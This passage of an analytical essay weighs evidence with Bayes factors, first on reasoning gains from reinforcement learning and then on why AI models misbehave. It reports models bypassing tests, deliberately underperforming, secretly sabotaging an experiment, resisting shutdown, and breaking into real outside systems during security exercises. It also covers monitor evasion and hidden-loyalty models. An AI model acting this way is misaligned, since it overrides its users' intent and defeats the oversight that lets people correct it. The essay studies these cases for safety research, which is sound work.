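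The word "Alright" contains no mathematics. If the gain came entirely from new mathematical ability, forcing it should change nothing, apart from noise. If the gain came from bringing out an existing ability, the word might recover anything from none of it to all of it. Take that as a uniform prior from 0 to 9.3 points, and suppose the standard error of the change is 1.4 points, a guess based on how much Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs of the same model varied. The observed rise of 3.2 points then gives

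$$B\approx\frac{0.106}{0.020}\approx5$$

in favour of bringing out. That is modest evidence, "substantial" on Jeffreys's scale, but ten thousand further questions without the intervention would have yielded nothing. More questions *with* the forced word would be worth having, since they would shrink the error on a quantity that the accounts disagree about. And the comparison is only with the extreme view that all of the gain is new. A mixture of new and existing ability would also predict a partial recovery.

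Another of their interventions had a larger effect but is harder to interpret. They let the untrained model write most of each answer and substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 per cent of positions. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. The borrowed tokens may carry the skill in dispute, so the result doesn't show that the untrained model already had nearly all of the ability. A weak chess player would also win many more games if a grandmaster chose one move in twenty-five, but that wouldn't mean the weak player already knew how to win them. Zhang and colleagues note that their results don't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning.

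The failed interventions also help explain the gain. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting the word by a fixed rule lowered the score from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. Another intervention kept the places where the two models disagreed but used the untrained model's first choice there, after the same "Alright" opening. The score reached only 14.7 per cent, against 18.4 with the trained model's choices. So neither a habit of pausing nor extra decisiveness explains most of the gain. The trained model contributes a good choice at the right moment, and whether to call that a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

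### Memorised answers

A sceptic could say that all of these gains come from memorisation, because reinforcement learning uses published problems and the tests are published too. If so, models should improve little or not at all on problems absent from the training data, whereas general skill should improve their results on those problems too, though perhaps by less.

Zhang and colleagues removed every AIME problem from 2022 and 2023 from their reinforcement learning data. The model's score on those 60 problems still rose from 8.9 to 15.6 per cent. It rose more on the 2024 and 2025 contests, from 11.2 to 23.0 per cent, but contests vary in difficulty, and 60 problems in each group are too few to support a strong conclusion about the difference.

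Yang's comparison covers more models. Its fresh material was 276 recent contest problems. Reliability on these problems rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points among models whose starting points nearly always finished in time, and by 3.5 among the rest. Only some of the problems are newer than every model in the study, so a breakdown by publication date would be a sharper test.

Physics provides a second check, because most of the developers who disclosed their training mix had included almost no physics. In Yang's study, reliability on physics rose in all 16 models whose starting points usually finished within the training allowance. If a rise and a fall are equally likely without carry-over, and the chance of a rise with carry-over could be anything above one half, the Bayes factor for carry-over is about 7,700. But the 16 models came from only seven starting models. Counting seven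 rises instead of 16 cuts the factor to 32, and even those seven results aren't fully independent, because they come from the same 300 problems. This is good evidence that the training improved something more general than recall of mathematics answers.

None of these comparisons shows whether the *starting* models had memorised test questions from the web. That memorisation carries over to the trained models, so it raises the scores both before and after training and has little effect on the gain. Detecting it requires rewritten or new questions.

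Suppose a model gets 80 per cent on a public test. Someone who thinks it has general skill expects about 80 right out of 100 new questions of equal difficulty, give or take 4. Someone who thinks it memorised much of the test might expect 50, give or take 5. (All these figures are invented.) If it gets 78, the Bayes factor for skill is

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{78}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{22}\approx1.5\times10^{7}.$$

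Ten thousand more questions from the public test would not have changed the odds, because both people expected a score of 80 per cent on those. A score of 65 on the new questions would favour memorisation by about 4.6 to 1, but it would be at least three standard errors from both predictions. It would be more likely that the model had memorised only part of the test or that the new questions were harder.

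## Why a model misbehaved

Suppose a company's coding agent deletes the software that monitors it. The agent may have been trying to speed up the system, in which case the company could just require a user's approval for deletions. If it wanted to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around that rule. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post on such investigations, calls the deletion a mistake if the AI didn't realise it was doing harm, and misalignment if it knowingly violated the user's intent. The deletion alone may be about as probable under either explanation.

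The post lists ten worrying incidents for which researchers later found a benign explanation. The cases were chosen because they had such explanations, so they don't provide a base rate. The post's distinction between benign and misaligned behaviour is also disputable. In one of the ten incidents, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive steps to finish its tasks, which the post attributes to excessive zeal. Anthropic later cited similar behaviour by the same model as an example of recklessness, which it counts as misalignment. Analysts who classify such behaviour differently will get different Bayes factors from the same evidence.

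### Testing a suspected motive

*Model Incrimination*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is part of model forensics, a new field that studies why a model acted as it did. The researchers built six environments in which models behave worryingly. In each, they read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to collect possible explanations. They then changed the prompt or the environment to test the explanations' predictions. Because nobody knows the true motive in these cases, they relied on agreement between independent experiments.

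In one environment, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library, but old errors in the library blocked the change. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. In its reasoning, it often remarked that fixing them would be a lot of work. If it was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors, which is what happened. A model that had misunderstood the task should sometimes say that somebody else in the same position ought to leave the errors alone, but Kimi K2 Thinking never said this.

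The researchers then asked whether the model knew that the user would object. A model that knew might try to hide the shortcut, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. It showed no tendency to choose a narrower review after cheating, which is only weak evidence that it didn't know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that knew would show this tendency with probability 0.3, and one that didn't know would show it with probability 0.02. Seeing the tendency would have favoured "it knew" by 15 to 1, but its absence favours "it didn't know" by only 0.98/0.7, or 1.4 to 1. The post likewise advises researchers to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, because the test may be faulty.

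Other environments led to different explanations. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test whose documentation described what would happen if the model scored too well. It often read that documentation as an instruction to underperform. The researchers also found that only the strongest models are strategic when they exploit flaws in how a task is scored.

Some misbehaviour is hard to explain as a mistake. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated laboratory, where it had objected to an experiment. It secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one of them, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it had to intervene subtly. A confused model would be very unlikely to write that, though a model playing a part in what it thought was a test might. In 12 of the 20 runs,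 Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8. Jeffreys's 1935 test for equal proportions gives a factor of 1.8 in favour of no difference, so these runs can't show whether the suspicion mattered.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models would sabotage a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why. In their version of the test, the model requests problems one at a time and must submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a warning that the next request will shut the machine down, so a model that allows the shutdown can't finish its task.

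They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five variations:

| Variation | Model requested the next problem at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| Same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

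(The first row doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown 93 per cent of the time. The count treats any other action as resistance, including an attempt to submit answers early.)

The key result is the third row, with no resistance in 1,000 runs. To calculate a Bayes factor, an analyst has to judge how probable that result was under each account. If unclear instructions caused the resistance, it would occur only if the new wording removed all the confusion. The advance notice hadn't done so, and Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording had left some resistance, so a reasonable probability might be between 0.3 and 0.9.

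If the model values its own survival, it must have put a clear order ahead of that drive every time to produce this result. Someone who imagines a strong drive might give this a probability of 0.05, while someone who thinks current models obey clear orders regardless of their other drives might give it 0.6. The table shows the Bayes factor in favour of unclear instructions for several combinations of these judgements.

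| Probability if the model values survival | 0.3 if instructions were unclear | 0.6 if instructions were unclear | 0.9 if instructions were unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The factors run from 0.5, which slightly favours self-preservation, to 18, which is "strong" evidence for unclear instructions on Jeffreys's scale. The factor changes threefold across a row and twelvefold down a column, so the answer depends mostly on whether a current model with a survival drive would still obey a clear order. If the analyst first gave self-preservation a 10 per cent probability, the final probability could be anywhere from 0.6 to 18 per cent.

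More runs would hardly narrow this range. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that a survival drive would always yield, and that otherwise the rate of resistance could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of seeing no resistance in $n$ runs is then

$$0.05+\frac{0.95}{n+1},$$

which is 0.059 for 100 runs and 0.051 for 1,000. It never falls below 0.05.

The last two rows of results add less evidence than they seem to. A drive that yielded to a clear order would probably also yield when the model had nothing left to do, so an analyst who multiplied three factors of 18 to get 5,832 would be counting one judgement three times. The threat to wipe the model was meant to trigger any survival drive, but the model may have judged the threat fake, which would leave it little reason to resist even if it had such a drive. In 33 per cent of the original runs with resistance, its reasoning considered whether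 the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With advance notice, that share rose to 89 per cent.

The researchers wrote the clearer wording after reading how Gemini failed, so they may have tailored it to that model. To check, they tested the same wording on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and neither resisted in 500 runs.

In the comments, a reader proposed a third account. Avoiding shutdown helps an AI with almost any task, and a capable model may recognise this but give explicit instructions more weight. One of the study's authors replied that the results fit a narrow version of this, in which the model avoids shutdown only because it would interrupt the current task. The author saw no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The narrow version and the unclear-instructions explanation predict the resistance and its disappearance about equally well, so the experiment barely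 separates them. Researchers could also test the reader's guess that a clear order about shutdown wouldn't prevent other harmful shortcuts.

Google DeepMind concludes that this environment alone shouldn't change anyone's view of self-preservation much. That seems right, given how much one judgement changes the Bayes factor. Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and also found that behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message, and none of these accounts obviously predicts that.

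### Would internal evidence be better?

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, also presented at ICML in 2026, gives a general reason why behaviour is hard to interpret. A test result depends partly on side factors, such as how the prompt is formatted. An analyst therefore has to average over these factors, as a marginal likelihood averages over unknown parameters.

Psychologists know a lot about side factors that affect human subjects, such as attention and working memory, and they start with good prior knowledge of how people might be solving a problem. Both kinds of knowledge are poor for language models, so many accounts can explain the same behaviour. The paper concludes that evidence about internal workings should count for more in studies of language models than in studies of people.

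In an invented example, a model fails a test. A model without the ability fails 95 per cent of the time. A model with the ability fails 10 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent if the prompt's format confuses it. If we know that the format confuses such models 5 per cent of the time, a capable model fails with probability 0.14, and the failure favours "no ability" by a Bayes factor of 6.8. If we instead put the chance of confusion at 50 per cent, the Bayes factor falls to 1.9. The same reasoning applies to motives. In the shutdown study, the decisive detail was a few sentences of the prompt.

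The premise is convincing, but the conclusion also assumes that we know how probable a given reading is under each account. Internal evidence is useful only if we do, and methods for reading networks have side factors of their own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional situations, because the neuroscientists had run a great many comparisons without correcting for their number.

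Méloux and colleagues got a similar result with BERT, a language model, after setting its weights at random so that it had learned nothing. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and found internal signals that correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity could also predict this to some extent. A random network still passes on some information about the words it receives. The researchers cite similar failures for most of the popular methods, including some that intervene on a network's parts.

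If a method gives a convincing explanation 90 per cent of the time when the explanation is true and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, a convincing explanation has a Bayes factor of only 1.5. Méloux and colleagues propose also running each method on a randomised copy of the network, as a null hypothesis. For simple classifiers like the one above, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call this test a very low bar. It is even lower for forensics, because the rival explanation is a trained network with a different motive, and a method could easily distinguish trained networks from random ones without distinguishing motives.

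In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the value of internal readings more directly. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers, then edits the prompt and samples new answers to see which edits change the behaviour. In one case, a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

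The researchers then asked an AI predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript. Others could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. On average, none of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and three families of predictors.

The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which were already in the transcript. They almost never described how that part of the prompt caused the behaviour. The tools sometimes helped the predictor and sometimes misled it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

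Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, and that investigators often use these tools to find out what a model believed rather than what would change its behaviour. They still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. Their study tested tools that read a network's internal activity. Researchers can also get much stronger evidence by changing that activity and watching the result, as in the earlier experiments that transplanted attention patterns. The ICML argument is right that behaviour leaves many explanations open, but editing the prompt may narrow them down more than looking inside the network.

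### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had believed the outside systems were part of a simulation.

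In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and revised that explanation. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, which favours conclusions that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also considered whether one model had assumed the attack was authorised.

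The clearest test concerned Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original transcript, with different cues added. If the model had thought the target was simulated, signs that it was real should have made an attack less likely. If it had thought it had permission, signs that access was forbidden should have had the same effect. If it didn't care whether the target was real or access was allowed, neither kind of cue should have changed how often it attacked.

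| Added cue | Runs in which the model acted on the target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing an established real business | 67% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Direct message forbidding access | 0% |

The published percentages are consistent with 48 runs per condition. If that number is right, Jeffreys's 1935 test gives a factor of about 4 in favour of the business record making no difference, and about 7,600 in favour of the notice making a difference. These factors concern the effects of the cues in one transcript, not the model's behaviour in general. In most of the actions that remained after the notice, the model only read information.

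This evidence counts strongly against the explanations that the model believed it was in a simulation or was completely indifferent. It doesn't establish that the model had thought about permission. As in the shutdown study, a model that generally obeys orders would stop when told to, whatever had led it to start. In Anthropic's reruns, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. The table fits both the explanation that the model assumed it had permission and the explanation that it never considered the question.

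#### The harder case of Claude Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it took harmful actions against real systems. Anthropic restarted it from just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the added signs. If it had gone ahead only in runs where it didn't write that the target might be real, the added signs should have cut the 45 per cent to about 6 per cent.

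That rules out the simplest version of honest belief, but a model might mention a doubt and still think a simulation much more likely. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17 per cent of the runs with added signs of reality and 10 per cent of those without. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the figures also include runs from an earlier point in the transcript. The signs may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it concluded. When Anthropic added a line stating that a host was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route every time, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

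A model can sincerely believe that a target is probably simulated and still be reckless to attack it, so honest belief and recklessness aren't really rival explanations here. To compare them, an analyst would first have to decide how much doubt should stop a careful agent.

The evidence for biased reasoning is better, though its most striking figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1 per cent of its actions. But the original model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. The copies lacked this context, and Anthropic asked them directly whether the output suggested a real system. A fairer comparison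 would have shown them the same instructions.

The change in the model's answers over time is harder to explain without assuming that its reasoning was biased. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in as many as 88 per cent of its answers. Within about 180 actions, this fell to about 15 per cent, and it was near zero when the plan succeeded. Signs of a real internet kept accumulating during this time, so unbiased reasoning should have moved the model's answers towards "real".

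Momentum, the tendency of a model to continue whatever its recent text has been doing, may explain part of this. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. The answers about real effects also rebounded to about 40 per cent after the software condensed the transcript a second time. A model driven by momentum could seem much like one that looks for excuses, and Anthropic suspects that momentum contributed to the bias.

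Readings of the model's internals added little. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 19 per cent of these, one tool described the surroundings as real. Calculating a Bayes factor from this would require knowing how often the tool gives the same description for a model that is sure it is in a simulation. Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive, which fits the CHIVE result.

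In another incident, an internal research model continued after its assigned target had gone offline. Anthropic restarted it from that point several times with a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, and the model took that option every time within four turns. That result would be surprising if the model had some hidden reason to break into systems, but not if it was determined to finish the exercise. Anthropic found no sign in any incident of goals beyond the assigned task. It couldn't identify a single cause in training and has given METR wide access to investigate independently.

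### Measuring the probabilities

Investigators could replace some of these judged probabilities with measured ones by testing their methods on models whose motives they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as undue deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. If a forensic test gave a positive result for 40 of 50 models with a hidden aim and 5 of 50 without one (invented figures), a positive result would have a Bayes factor of about 8 in favour of a hidden aim. Models that share a behaviour aren't fully independent, however, so the 56 may count as only 14 cases.

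*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests building two models that take the same harmful action, one knowingly and one by mistake, and checking whether an investigator can tell them apart. This would match real investigations even more closely, but the measured rates would apply to a real incident only if motives that researchers implant leave the same traces as motives that arise in ordinary training.
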